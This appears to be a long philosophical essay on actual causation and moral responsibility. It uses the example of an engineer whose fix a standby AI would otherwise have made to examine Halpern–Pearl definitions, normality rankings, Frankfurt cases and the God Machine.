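An example from Hall is even more awkward for the engineer. A train is approaching a fork, and a signaller flips a switch that sends it down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train reaches the station either way. It seems wrong to say she caused it to arrive.

Halpern reports that Hall uses the variables F, which is 1 if the switch is flipped, and RT and LT, which represent whether the train takes the right or the left track.

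RT = F

LT = not F

Arrives = RT or LT

Compare the engineer's equations when the AI is always armed, so that A stays at 1:

B = not H

O = H or B

RT is a copy of F. If we replace RT with F, the last railway equation becomes "Arrives = F or LT", and the two models are identical. (A variable for whether the left track is open would correspond to A.) The three definitions must therefore give the same result for the flip as for the repair, and under all three the flip is a cause of the arrival. Under the modified definition, we hold LT at 0 as the witness and leave the switch set to the left. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, just as the program stays unrepaired when B is frozen.

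*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives a rule for choosing variables that helps separate doing a task from choosing the route by which it gets done. Possibilities that exclude one another belong in a single variable, and separate variables should be free to vary separately. A train cannot be on both tracks, so one variable for the track would be better than the separate variables LT and RT. With that variable, the train arrives whatever value it takes, and the flip is not a cause under any of the definitions. Combining the variables would be a mistake for Suzy and Billy, because both rocks could hit the bottle, or neither could. It would also be a mistake for the engineer, because two people can patch the same fault, and many faults ship unpatched.

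The two stories also differ in whether the routes share a source. If we add a variable for the train's setting out and set it to 0, neither track delivers a train, so the train's departure is a but-for cause of its arrival and the switch only steers it. The engineer's route has a source independent of the AI, so her repair still produces a working release if we take the AI away.

She would be in the signaller's position if the AI had written two patches and would install the second at noon unless she picked the first. She picks the first, and the release works. Without the AI she would have had no patch to pick, and it is natural to say that she chose a fix but did not make one. Many approval steps in automated work are like this.

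The contrast between the engineer and the signaller weakens as the AI's reliability, r, rises. If the AI is unreliable, the fault might go unfixed, whereas the train has to take one track or the other. If the AI is perfect, someone is certain to fix the fault, and the only remaining difference is who does the work. Even that difference is less clear under Hall's principle that production is transitive. The flip produces the train's run along the right-hand track, and that run produces its arrival, so the flip produces the arrival too.

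Halpern and Hitchcock also consider variables for whether each track is blocked. Under the older definitions, the flip is then a cause of the arrival, since the train would have needed the flip to arrive if the left track had been blocked. Under the modified definition it is not a cause, because the left track was in fact clear. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this result under the older definitions by restricting the witnesses a modeller may use.

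### Normality

Someone leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually heavy traffic, and gets home ten minutes late. People blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would have helped just as much. When they imagine things going differently, they tend to change what was exceptional rather than what was routine. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) turns this observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller into a condition on causes.

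A *world* here is a complete list of values for the variables in the model. Each world s has a rank κ(s), and a higher rank means a stranger world. The test of necessity, AC2(a), gains one requirement:

κ(witness world) ≤ κ(actual world)

The witness must be at least as normal as what happened. Halpern first considered requiring it to be strictly more normal, but then nobody's vote would be a cause of a 6–5 election result if every way of voting were equally normal.

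His main example is called bogus prevention. An assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and this equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire that either a match or lightning could start. The older definitions therefore make the antidote a cause. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the assassin's restraint are each part of a cause.

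Halpern gives rank 0 to coffee with nothing in it, rank 1 to coffee with either poison or antidote, and rank 2 to coffee with both. He concludes that the witness, in which the coffee contains only poison, is less normal than the actual world, in which it contains only antidote. But both worlds have rank 1, and the witness passes the test if it is at least as normal as the actual world. His conclusion follows only if poisoning is less normal than giving an antidote, which is easy to accept. In his 2015 paper, Halpern avoids the problem by allowing worlds to be incomparable, so the witness fails if neither world is at least as normal as the other.

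Once that witness fails, the assassin's restraint is not a cause either, because it would need the same witness. The survival then has no cause in the model. Halpern suggests that this may be acceptable, because an event that people expected all along may not need a cause. This resembles the first reaction to McDermott's wall, that the window was never in danger. A company with a near-perfect AI on standby could say the same about its working release.

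The condition gives modellers a good deal of freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that anyone can defeat a causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. They reply that evidence constrains the ranking. People's judgements respond to how often things happen, morality, institutional policies, and how organs and machines are supposed to work. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern adds a formal limit for the updated definition. Under suitable normality assumptions, adding variables that preserve the relations among the old ones can turn a cause into a non-cause, but not the reverse.

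### Ranking the engineer's morning

None of these papers discusses a standby AI, so the ranks below are an extrapolation. Suppose an armed AI that ignores a fault adds 2 to a world's rank. Arming a standby AI adds 1 while such AIs are rare, and leaving it off adds 1 once every release has one. The engineer's work or absence adds nothing, because each engineer leaves most faults to other people.

| World | Rank while standby AIs are rare | Rank once they are standard |
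|---|---|---|
| What happened: she fixes the fault and the armed AI stays idle | 1 | 0 |
| She does nothing and nobody arms an AI | 0 | 1 |
| She does nothing and the armed AI does nothing | 3 | 2 |

The older definitions can use the second row as a witness. That row passes while standby AIs are rare and fails once they are standard. An engineer could therefore make the same repair in two different years and cause the release to work only in the earlier one, because other companies switched on their AIs in between. The modified definition has to keep A at 1, so the only possible witness for her repair alone is the third row, which fails in both columns.

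The assumption about her absence also matters. If staying away would have been a breach of duty, both witnesses become less normal, and she might fail the test even in a building with no AI. Halpern considers a similar question about a hospital with a hundred doctors, one of whom is assigned to Billy and treats him. The doctor's treatment counts as a cause of his recovery because the comparison is with a world where no doctor is assigned to him and none treats him, which is even more normal.

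Suzy's throw raises the same difficulty. Under the older definitions, the witness can be a world where neither child throws, which is not strange, but under the modified definition it must be a world where Billy throws and his perfectly accurate rock misses. Halpern says that the normality condition carries over to the modified definition unchanged. He uses it there against the railway witness, in which the train fails to take the track that the switch is set to. He also uses it on a version of the coffee story in which the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, but the witness has the assassin adding poison without the antidote. He does not apply the condition to Suzy's witness in the 2015 paper.

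If one does, and ranks Billy's miss as abnormal, Suzy's throw alone is no longer a cause. But the two throws together have an excellent witness, the world where nobody throws, and the minimality condition no longer removes the pair, because neither throw qualifies by itself. This has the bad result that Billy becomes part of a cause of the shattering although his rock hit nothing. The idle AI becomes part of a cause in the same way in the left-hand column of the table.

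One could reply that rocks thrown by children often miss, whatever the story stipulates, so Billy's miss is normal enough. The same reply works for an AI that overlooks one fault in five, but not for one that almost never fails. An armed AI that ignores a fault also violates the norm for how machines are supposed to work.

A better response is to use normality to grade causes instead of excluding them, as Halpern and Hitchcock propose in their later paper. A cause then ranks according to its best witness, meaning one that no other witness for it exceeds in normality, and people call the highest-ranked cause "the" cause. Since AC2 is unchanged, the pair of throws again doesn't count as a cause. The engineer's repair is still a cause. If the AI is very reliable, the repair's best witness is less normal and the repair gets a lower grade, but no other single event in the model is a rival cause.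 Grading also fits the mixed reactions to the wall better than a yes-or-no answer does.

### Leaving the backup out

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Sander Beckers (2025) uses equations that can allow a variable more than one value. For example, an equation may set a variable to 1 in some circumstances and allow either 0 or 1 in others. To ignore a backup, Beckers replaces its influence on the outcome with this kind of indeterminacy, so no one has to imagine a perfect machine breaking down.

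In the rock-throwing example, Beckers simplifies the model by cutting the link from "Billy's rock hits" to "bottle shatters". In the simplified model, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it and may or may not shatter otherwise, so it might have survived if she had not thrown. Beckers defines an actual cause as an event on which the outcome counterfactually depends in some permitted simplification of the model. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause.

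Cuts must be restricted, since otherwise one could cut Suzy out and credit Billy. In a model with ordinary equations, Beckers's conditions require that a cut leave no path from the first variable to the second, and that the remaining inputs, at their actual values, still guarantee what actually happened.

The engineer's model has four links. Cutting the one from B to O is allowed, because H = 1 still guarantees a working release:

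O = 1 if H = 1; otherwise O may be 0 or 1

Her repair is a cause, because the release might have failed if she had done nothing. To test whether the AI is also a cause, we check which links can be cut. The link from H to O cannot be cut, because B was 0, and that value cannot guarantee a working release by itself. The link from H to B cannot be cut either, because an armed AI would have stepped in without her repair, and the AI did not step in. The only other link that can be cut is the one from A to B. The AI is not a cause, because the release does not depend on the AI's being armed when no link is cut, and every permitted cut disconnects the two.

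When both fixes go in together, either one guarantees the release, so we may cut out either, and each counts as a cause. Beckers's definition handles the railway case less well. With Hall's variables, we can cut the link from the left track to the arrival, and then the train might not have arrived if the signaller had left the switch alone. Her flip therefore counts as a cause, for the same reason as the engineer's repair. The definition removes the need for a strange witness, but the modeller must still notice that the train's two tracks belong in one variable.

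The AI's reliability makes little difference to whether the engineer is a cause. If the AI sometimes fails, its equation is already open, because B may be 0 or 1 when the AI is armed and the engineer does nothing. The release might then have failed without her, so no cut is necessary. If the AI is perfect, one cut gives the same answer. Her status as a cause is therefore the same at r = 0.99 and r = 1. The strict but-for test fails at both values because her absence would not have made failure certain.

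Beckers thinks that definitions of causation have neglected the question of why anyone should care what happens in a model with a link missing. His answer is that people are rarely certain of their model, and that causal statements help them to learn and communicate its structure. A simpler model that allows more possibilities could still be true, though each link removed makes it less plausible. This answer is persuasive for an AI that a company installed last week, but less so for one with a record of ten thousand releases, where the company has good reason to think that the link exists. A newcomer can still learn which part of the system produced the release from the statement that the engineer caused it, but "the release might have failed without her" is then true only in a weak sense.

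### Describing the release more finely

David Lewis returned to preemption in *Causation as Influence* (2000), where he no longer asked only whether the effect would have happened without the cause. He argued that one event influences another if a range of small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second happened, and that one event causes another if a chain of such influences connects them.

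Suppose that on a slower morning the engineer installs her fix at 11:40. Had she finished at 11:30, the program would have been sound ten minutes sooner. Had she written the patch as one long function instead of three short ones, the program that ran at noon would have contained that function. But if the idle AI had been different, for example in its coding style, the released program would have been exactly the same. The engineer therefore influences the release in many ways, while the AI has almost no influence on it, however reliable it is.

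In the equations, this means replacing O with a three-valued variable: 0 if the release fails, 1 if it works with the AI's patch, and 2 if it works with hers. Her repair is a but-for cause of the value 2. Anyone can read the patch and see which one it is, so defining the new variable need not presuppose what caused the outcome, as defining a value like "shattered by Suzy's rock" did.

But it does not follow that she caused the release to *work*. In the hospital story with two reliable doctors, Halpern counts Monday's treatment as a cause of Billy's being well on both Tuesday and Wednesday. His being well on both days implies that he is alive, yet the treatment is not a cause of his being alive, since the illness would not have killed him. Halpern notes that Lewis's theory implicitly allows us to infer that a cause of a detailed effect also causes a vaguer effect that the detailed one implies,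 and that his own theory does not. Without that inference, a but-for argument shows that the engineer is an author of this particular program but leaves open whether she is an author of there being a program that works.

Describing events finely can also make too many things count as causes. A colleague who kept her talking for ten minutes influenced when the program became sound. The AI's inspection may have slowed the server by a millisecond. Lewis has to treat such influences as too slight to count, and where he draws that line will depend on people's interests.

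Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that metaphysical speculation can settle whether a delayed fire is the same fire, and ask instead which variables a model needs. They describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck. If only the door matters, the model only needs to record whether he gives it a solid push. If he has also forgotten to disarm an alarm that any push will set off, the model needs a third value for an ordinary push, which would set off the alarm without opening the door.

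The same test applies to the release. A programmer who has to extend the patch next month will find the job easier or harder depending on whether the engineer or the AI wrote it, so a model that includes that programmer needs the finer variable. A model that includes only a customer who wants the program to run at noon doesn't need it, because either patch gives the customer the same result. The finer description does show that the engineer made a difference, but only to something the customer never asked for.

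## Frankfurt cases and responsibility under an AI monitor

The customer may not care who wrote the patch, but the engineer's manager has to decide whether to thank her for it. Whether she deserves thanks is a question about moral authorship, and on a long-standing view the answer depends partly on whether she could have done otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states this view as the principle that someone who could not have acted differently is not morally responsible for her act. "Responsible" here means that praise, blame, gratitude or resentment towards her would be appropriate. The principle fits ordinary excuses. If Kurt steals John's lunch, we blame him, but we stop when we learn that a bully or a neurological disorder compelled him to do it. Until about fifty years ago, both sides in the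 debate over free will usually took the principle for granted.

With a standby AI, the engineer could have ignored the fault, but the release would still have worked because the AI would have repaired it. The AI therefore removes alternatives to the outcome but not to her act. To remove those too, an AI would have to be able to make *her* repair the fault. Philosophers have argued about an imaginary man with that kind of power since Harry Frankfurt described him in 1969.

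### Jones and Black

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) begins with cases in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In the first case, Jones is so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him. In the second, he panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, so he is not responsible for the act. In the third, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible in this third case as he would have been without the threat.

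A defender of the principle can reply that the third Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is clearly going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide and act as Black wants. Readers can choose whatever method they think would remove every alternative, such as hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of the brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

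Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him or to withhold praise he would normally deserve. Without Black, Jones would do the same thing for the same reasons. A fact that does not help explain why someone acted should not affect how we judge him for it. People excuse those who "couldn't help it" only because they assume that this explains the action. Frankfurt would replace the principle with a weaker one: a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

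In a footnote, Frankfurt allows a machine to take Black's place. Suppose the engineer's company has given her a brain implant, and an AI uses it to predict whether she will decide to repair the fault. If the AI predicts that she will leave it, the implant makes her decide to repair it. As it happens, she decides to repair it because she wants the release to work, and the implant only records. Unlike a standby AI, which would repair the fault in her place, this AI, the *monitor*, would work through her.

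### What the monitor reads

Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide on one option and never when he was about to decide on the other. In Fischer's (2012) *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, a raised left eyebrow shows that Jones will shortly choose to vote for Obama, and a raised right eyebrow shows that he will choose the Republican. A computer chip intervenes only after the right eyebrow rises. Cases in which the monitor relies on such a *prior sign* involve early preemption, because the process that would have forced the decision never begins.

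In 1998 the philosophers Alfred Mele and David Robb described a backup that needs no advance sign of what the person will decide. Bob is thinking about whether to steal Ann's car. Black has already started a process in Bob's brain, which Bob cannot notice and which does not influence his thinking. The process will cause Bob to decide to steal the car at a set moment, unless he makes that decision on his own at the same moment. Bob does decide on his own at that moment, and nothing earlier determined that he would.

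Mele and Robb's case is late preemption, since the backup runs the whole time and fails to produce the decision only because Bob's own thinking produces it. It differs from the case of Suzy and Billy, where Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, because Bob's thinking and Black's process are due to finish at the same instant. Mele and Robb stipulate that Bob's own thinking takes effect. A reader who doubts that this is possible will instead see overdetermination, with a decision that is only partly Bob's.

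| Backup | What it reads | When it would act | What it does on the actual morning | Causal type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a prior sign | A sign that comes before her decision | Before she decides, if the sign is unfavourable | Watches | Early preemption |
| Mele and Robb's process | Nothing | At the moment of decision, unless she makes the decision herself | Runs without effect | Late preemption |
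| Standby AI | The program, just before noon | After her chance to repair it | Inspects the program and stands down | Early preemption |

### The dilemma

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed an objection to the prior sign in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose the monitor reads the sign at 10:59 and the engineer decides at 11:00. Either her state at 10:59 determines her decision or it does not.

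If it does not, she can still begin to decide at eleven to leave the fault, even though the monitor has seen a favourable sign. She therefore has an alternative, and the case is not a counterexample to the principle.

If it does, the case assumes that earlier events determined her decision. Many defenders of the principle are incompatibilists, who think nobody is responsible for an act that earlier events determined. They will not agree that she is responsible, so an example that needs their agreement assumes what it was supposed to prove.

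Fischer replies to the second half of this dilemma by asking the incompatibilist to agree at first only that *if* Jones is not responsible, the reason is not that he lacked an alternative. Fischer then argues separately that determination does not threaten responsibility apart from its effect on alternatives. This avoids the charge of begging the question, but the example no longer refutes the principle by itself. An incompatibilist who thinks that determination excludes responsibility because it excludes alternatives has little reason to grant even the conditional.

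Fischer suspects that a survey would find most philosophers in the field unconvinced that Frankfurt cases refute the principle, and he mentions journals that have stopped publishing articles on them. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, likewise says that some combination of the dilemma and other replies is widely accepted.

### A predictor that is almost always right

No real AI would predict decisions perfectly. Suppose the monitor predicted on 1,000 mornings that the engineer would repair the fault, and she did so on 999 of them. This monitor requires neither certainty nor an assumption of determinism, so can it avoid the dilemma?

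Whether she had an alternative depends on where the one error came from. Her state that morning may have determined her decision, and the monitor may have misread that state because its sensor was too coarse. In that case the error is no evidence about her freedom. Alternatively, the sensor may have been faultless and her decision still open. She could then have left the fault on any of the 1,000 mornings after the monitor had stood down, and the figure of 999 out of 1,000 measures how she tends to use her freedom. A colleague who knows her well might predict her almost as accurately, and nobody would say that the colleague had taken away her alternatives. She would still have the alternative if the monitor's accuracy rose to 99.9999 per cent, though she would take it less often.

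A nearly perfect predictor therefore does not escape the dilemma. This matters less for the engineer than it seems to, because neither half of the dilemma gives us a reason to credit her less because of the monitor. If her decision was open, she had an alternative, and the principle itself allows us to praise her. If it was not, an incompatibilist will deny that she is responsible, but would have denied it before the company installed the monitor. Only someone who thinks that people can often do otherwise in a determined world, and that responsibility requires this, has to say that the monitor makes her less responsible.

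The kind of error also matters more than the total number. David Hunt and Derk Pereboom have designed "buffer" cases, in which the device watches for something that must happen before a person *can* decide otherwise. In Pereboom's best-known example, a man considers cheating on his taxes. He could decide not to cheat only if he first paid a certain amount of attention to moral reasons, and a device would make him cheat if he paid that much. He never does, and he cheats on his own. Paying that much attention would not have guaranteed an honest decision, so the story does not require determinism.

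An AI could work like this if its only errors were false alarms. Suppose that the engineer never leaves a fault without first seriously considering it, and that she considers it on 20 mornings in 100. On five of those she would leave the fault, and on 15 she would repair it anyway. A monitor that intervenes whenever she starts considering it will catch every case in which she would have left the fault. On the other 80 mornings the repair is entirely hers, although she could not have decided against it without first triggering the monitor. But on 15 mornings the monitor forces her to make a repair that she would have chosen herself. A company could thus guarantee her decision without predicting it, but only by intervening four times as often as necessary.

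Lockie argues that Pereboom's newer tax cases still do not overturn the principle. One remaining worry is that the engineer could have started considering the alternative, which seems to be something she does, not just something that happens to her.

### Flickers of freedom

Even under an infallible monitor, Jones could have raised his right eyebrow instead of his left. Defenders of the principle call this remaining possibility a *flicker of freedom* and argue that a person who has one does not lack alternatives. *The Flicker of Freedom* sets out this reply and argues that it fails.

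Fischer answers that an alternative can explain why someone is responsible only if it is *robust*. It must at least involve voluntary behaviour, which an involuntary eyebrow movement does not. It would be strange if Jones deserved praise for his vote because his forehead might have twitched differently. This answer is convincing for the eyebrow case but less so for the buffer cases, where the alternative may well be voluntary. Pereboom therefore also requires, roughly, that the person could have understood that she would avoid responsibility by taking the alternative. As far as an engineer can tell, starting to wonder whether to skip a repair does not yet free her from responsibility, so it is not a robust alternative by this standard.

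Frankfurt himself points out a second flicker, which is that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. When the backup is a monitor, this is a choice only in a weak sense, because Jones makes it just by starting to decide one way or the other, without knowing that he is making it. With a standby AI, the engineer has a full choice, because she can deliberately leave the fault alone, for reasons, and the repair is then the AI's. Her act therefore satisfies the principle of alternative possibilities, and we can credit her with the repair without taking a side on Frankfurt. Whether she deserves credit for the working release is a separate question.

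### From the act to the outcome

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responsibility for an act from responsibility for its consequences. For example, if Meghan puts salt in Sean's tea, she is responsible both for her act of ruining the tea and for the consequence that the tea is ruined.

In 1978 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed a *principle of possible prevention* for consequences, which holds that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it. This principle threatens the engineer's responsibility more than the principle about acts does, because it applies even if nobody tampers with her brain. The dilemma about determinism does not help her either, because the standby AI inspects a program, whether or not her decision was determined.

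In van Inwagen's example, a man named Ryder is on a runaway horse that he can steer but not stop. He dislikes Romans, so at a crossroads he takes the road to Rome, hoping the horse will injure some of them. Without his knowing it, all the roads lead to Rome. Van Inwagen concludes that Ryder is not responsible for the horse's passing through Rome. He treats particular events differently, because he thinks an event with different causes would have been a different event. On this view, Jones could have prevented the particular event he brought about, even if Black would have produced another just like it. An engineer could likewise claim responsibility for the release of this patch, but not for the fact that the release works.

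Fischer and Mark Ravizza reply with a case called Erosion, from *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Betty, a saboteur, plants explosives in a glacier and sets off an avalanche that crushes an enemy camp. She does not know that the glacier is already eroding. If she had done nothing, ice and rock would have broken loose a little later, and a natural avalanche would have crushed the camp at the same moment. Fischer and Ravizza hold that Betty is responsible for the camp's destruction even though she could not have prevented it.

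Ryder differs from Betty as the railway signaller differs from the engineer. Ryder steers something that is already on its way to the outcome, whereas Betty starts a process of her own and so keeps another from starting. The principle of possible prevention seems right for steering but wrong for preemption like Betty's, and van Inwagen's example is a case of steering.

Björnsson (2021) argues for almost this division in *Being implicated*, a study of guilt over outcomes. In a *backup case*, a person controls whether a process leads to an outcome that another process would otherwise have ensured. Suzy breaks a neighbour's window just before Billy would have broken it, and the neighbour can reasonably be angry with her about the window. In a *switching case*, the person only changes how a process already under way reaches its end. Rob diverts a runaway train full of dynamite towards a town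 to save his handcar, not knowing that the train's original track leads to the same town. Björnsson says that one can be indignant with Rob for risking people's lives, but not over the deaths.

Björnsson explains both verdicts in the same way. A person is responsible for an outcome only if it happened because of something morally relevant about her, such as a lack of concern. The window is broken because Suzy didn't care about the neighbour, but Rob's attitude to risk does not explain why the townspeople died. He notes that people make similar judgements where nobody is to blame, for example that a sheet of paper is on the floor because the first gust of wind blew it off the desk, even if a second gust would have done the same.

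The explanation also applies to gratitude. Lara helps a lost stranger, who then arrives on time, and Steve, standing nearby, would have helped if she hadn't. The stranger can still be grateful to Lara that he arrived on time. On this account, the manager can also thank the engineer for the working release, as long as it works because she cared about it.

Björnsson finds an exception that becomes awkward once AI can replace people. Adele is on her way to buy a dangerous drug when Doug, a dealer, sells it to her, and she dies as a result. Björnsson thinks Doug is not an appropriate target of anger over her death if she was going to a pharmacy with a valid prescription. But he is if she was going to another dealer, even though she would have died anyway, because she would have needed somebody as callous as Doug and he was that person. Björnsson thinks the same of a copywriter for a fascist party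 when many others would have taken the job.

Suppose that an AI would have written the advertisements if the copywriter had not. If an AI cannot be callous in the relevant sense, the campaign no longer needs a callous writer, and the copywriter's case starts to resemble the pharmacy case. He would then have less to feel guilty about than he would have had a few years earlier, only because the party has since bought some software. Few people will welcome that result. One reply is that the campaign still depends on the callousness of whoever built or set up the AI for this purpose. This seems right for a system designed to write propaganda, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose one.

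### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza think that responsibility requires *guidance control* but not *regulative control*. Only regulative control involves alternatives. Zhao (2026) explains in *Killing and letting die* that, on their account, a person has guidance control of her conduct if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. The engineer's ordinary deliberation is such a mechanism. If someone had told her that the company had cancelled the release, she would have postponed the repair. The monitor's implant is not part of that mechanism, because it never operated.

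Responsibility for a consequence also requires a suitable path from the person's conduct to the result. Fischer and Ravizza test the path by changing what the person does and excluding any rival process that did not actually begin. The camp survives if Betty sets off no explosives and no natural avalanche occurs, so she passes. The engineer also passes, because the release fails if she makes no repair and the AI does not step in. The test closely resembles the Halpern–Pearl method of keeping the idle backup inactive.

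Zhao turns the account into a procedure for hospitals. One imagines removing each contribution in turn, holds background conditions such as roles and protocols fixed, and asks whether the outcome would change. A "consequence-particular" is an outcome described in detail, such as this death in this manner, while a "consequence-universal" is the bare fact that the patient dies. A person can be responsible for a consequence-universal even if it would have occurred without their act.

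The procedure gives uncertain results when there is a backup. In one of Zhao's cases, parents refuse surgery for a baby with a blocked intestine, and a physician either lets the baby die of dehydration or gives a lethal injection. Zhao concludes that the physician is not responsible for the bare fact of the death in either version, because it would have happened anyway. He compares this with Fischer and Ravizza's own case of a train whose tracks lead to the same destination. But the injection is a separate cause that kills the baby before dehydration can, rather than a redirection of the dehydration. It is similar to Betty's avalanche, which crushes the camp before the natural one can.

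The same choice arises in the office case. If we count the standby AI as a protocol and hold it fixed, the release would have worked without the engineer's repair, and nobody gets credit for it, since the AI did not act either. If we count the AI as a competing trigger and set it aside, the release depends on her. Zhao sets competing triggers aside when he discusses a man who watches his cousin drown, but the procedure has no rule for when to do so. We can draw a reasonable rule from the verdict on Betty, which is to set aside whatever never began.

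### Leaving the task to the AI

Fischer and Ravizza test their account on omissions with a case called Sharks. John sees a child drowning and thinks he could easily save her, but he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks between him and the child would have stopped him from reaching her. John is to blame for not trying, but Fischer and Ravizza hold that he is not responsible for the fact that she wasn't saved.

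Betty is responsible and John is not, although neither the backup avalanche nor the sharks did anything. The avalanche would have crushed the camp by itself, so it is a rival route to the outcome, and the test sets it aside. The sharks would not have drowned the child. They were an obstacle already in the water, and with them there, nothing John could do would have led to a rescue.

An engineer who leaves the fault to the AI can be in several positions, and only some resemble John's.

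Suppose first that she stays at home and the AI repairs the fault. She gets no credit for the working release, just as John gets no blame for the death. She may still deserve blame for neglecting her work. But if she switched the AI on herself before leaving, the release works because of something she did, so she can claim credit for arranging the repair, though not for making it.

Suppose next that the AI tries and fails, so the release fails. If she could have repaired the fault, nothing like the sharks would have stopped her, and the failure depends on her absence. How far we blame her depends on what she knew. If the backup's reliability is 0.99, she takes a one-in-a-hundred risk each time she stays at home, which may be reasonable for a photo app and reckless for an infusion pump. A reckless risk is just as reckless on days when the release succeeds, although nobody is then angry with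 her about a failed release.

In the real counterpart to Sharks, the AI had locked the program before failing and would have rejected any change from her. She doesn't know about the lock and does nothing. Like John, she is responsible for not trying but not for the failure of the release.

Shared neglect complicates this. Björnsson describes three passers-by who each ignore a man trapped under a beam that took two people to lift. None of them could have saved him alone, so each seems to be in John's position, yet it seems right for each to feel guilty about the man's death. He died because *they* did not care enough, and each person's indifference is part of that explanation. John's case is different because sharks cannot share in the indifference. The same reasoning applies when a fault takes two engineers to repair and both stay at home because they expect the AI to handle it. If relying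 on the AI was careless, neither can excuse herself by pointing to the other's absence.

### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer that monitors everyone rather than one engineer. The God Machine reads people's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without their noticing. It acts only against grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, and does not interfere with petty theft or tax evasion. When someone is about to decide to commit a grave wrong, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea.

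For anyone who never comes close to a decision the machine would override, the machine is like Black in Frankfurt's case, ready to intervene but never doing so. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the machine partly with a similar case. A "freaky mechanism" in your brain would have made you decide rightly if you had been about to decide wrongly, but you decide rightly without its help. They see no reason to withhold praise, because the mechanism stayed idle and you decided for the same reasons as a person without one.

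Savulescu and Persson accept that their God Machine would take away some freedom. The law forbids murder but leaves people able to commit it, whereas the machine would remove that ability. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes a passage from their 2012 paper in which they answer that the absence of victims would outweigh this loss. John Harris, their long-standing critic, thinks the machine would be horrific. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he asks whether anything can count as a moral enhancement if it denies people the choice to try to be good.

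Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, makes a political objection. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which a person is unfree if she lives under someone else's power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. Pettit's example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave does as he likes, but only as long as the master's mood lasts, so he is not free. The God Machine's techniques would work just as well on choices that have nothing to do with murder, and Sparrow concludes that the machine dominates even people it never interferes with.

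This objection does not conflict with Frankfurt's claim about praise. If the slave stops to help an injured traveller, the traveller owes him thanks, whoever owns him. Frankfurt's remark that natural forces could play Black's part shows that responsibility and domination are separate questions. Replacing Black with freak weather changes nothing about Jones's responsibility, but it ends the domination, because nobody has power over Jones through the weather, or over Betty through the glacier.

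Persson and Savulescu answer Harris's related charge of slavery by pointing out that laws also limit what people may do, yet citizens of a decent state are not slaves. They also suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine prevents. This is the right kind of reply to a republican, since Pettit does not count interference as domination when the people subject to it can control and contest it. But Persson and Savulescu also say that some acts should stay irrevocably forbidden and others irrevocably permitted, and that if assembly members were about to decide to change the status of one, the machine should interfere with their decision. On those questions, voters would have no more control over the machine than slaves have over their masters.

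They also point out that billions of people live contentedly with the idea of an all-powerful God who knows their thoughts. A consistent republican could say that such a God would dominate them too. The comparison shows that many people tolerate an unused power if they trust whoever has it. But Pettit's slave may trust his master too, and on Pettit's view he is still dominated.

A standby AI has far less power than the God Machine, since it can replace the engineer's work but cannot alter her wishes. The republican question still applies to the people who control it. If the company can move the AI's starting time from 11:50 to 11:05 whenever it likes, she repairs faults only with the company's permission, even in a year when it never changes the time. Fixing the starting time, showing it to her, and letting her challenge any change beforehand would remove much of that dependence without making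 the backup less reliable.

### Knowing about the backup

People who work with a standby AI usually know that it is there, unlike the agents in these cases. Black stays hidden from Jones, and the chip in Fischer's version is secret. Betty doesn't know about the erosion, and Lara doesn't know about Steve.

Some of the arguments rely on the person not knowing about the mechanism. Harris compares the freaky mechanism to a locked room, which you are not free to leave whether or not you know about the lock. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who decides to stay in the room stays freely, because a lock he doesn't know about cannot affect his thinking. They extend this to someone who doesn't know whether the door is locked and chooses not to check. Someone who has tried the handle and knows that the door is locked is in neither position. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought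 Experiment*, makes this point about the God Machine, arguing that we praise people for not committing atrocities because they know that they could, but in a world with the machine everyone knows that they could not.

Frankfurt's answer is the third Jones, who heard the threat and knew he would have given in to it, but acted on his own earlier decision. Knowing about a backup does not take away responsibility unless the knowledge moves the person to act. Frankfurt admits that it is hard to tell whether it did, and Jones himself may not know.

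The engineer's knowledge of the AI also affects what we can infer about her from the repair. If she believes the program will fail without her, working through her break shows concern for the customers. If she knows that an AI will fix the fault at ten to twelve and has never missed one, she must have some other reason, since the customers are safe anyway. Perhaps she enjoys the work, wants to keep her skills, or does not want her name missing from the change log. These can be good reasons, and the manager can admire the patch and the skill behind it. But it would be odd to thank her for saving the release, unless she doubted the AI and made the repair partly for that reason.

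## Measures of the human's share in the outcome

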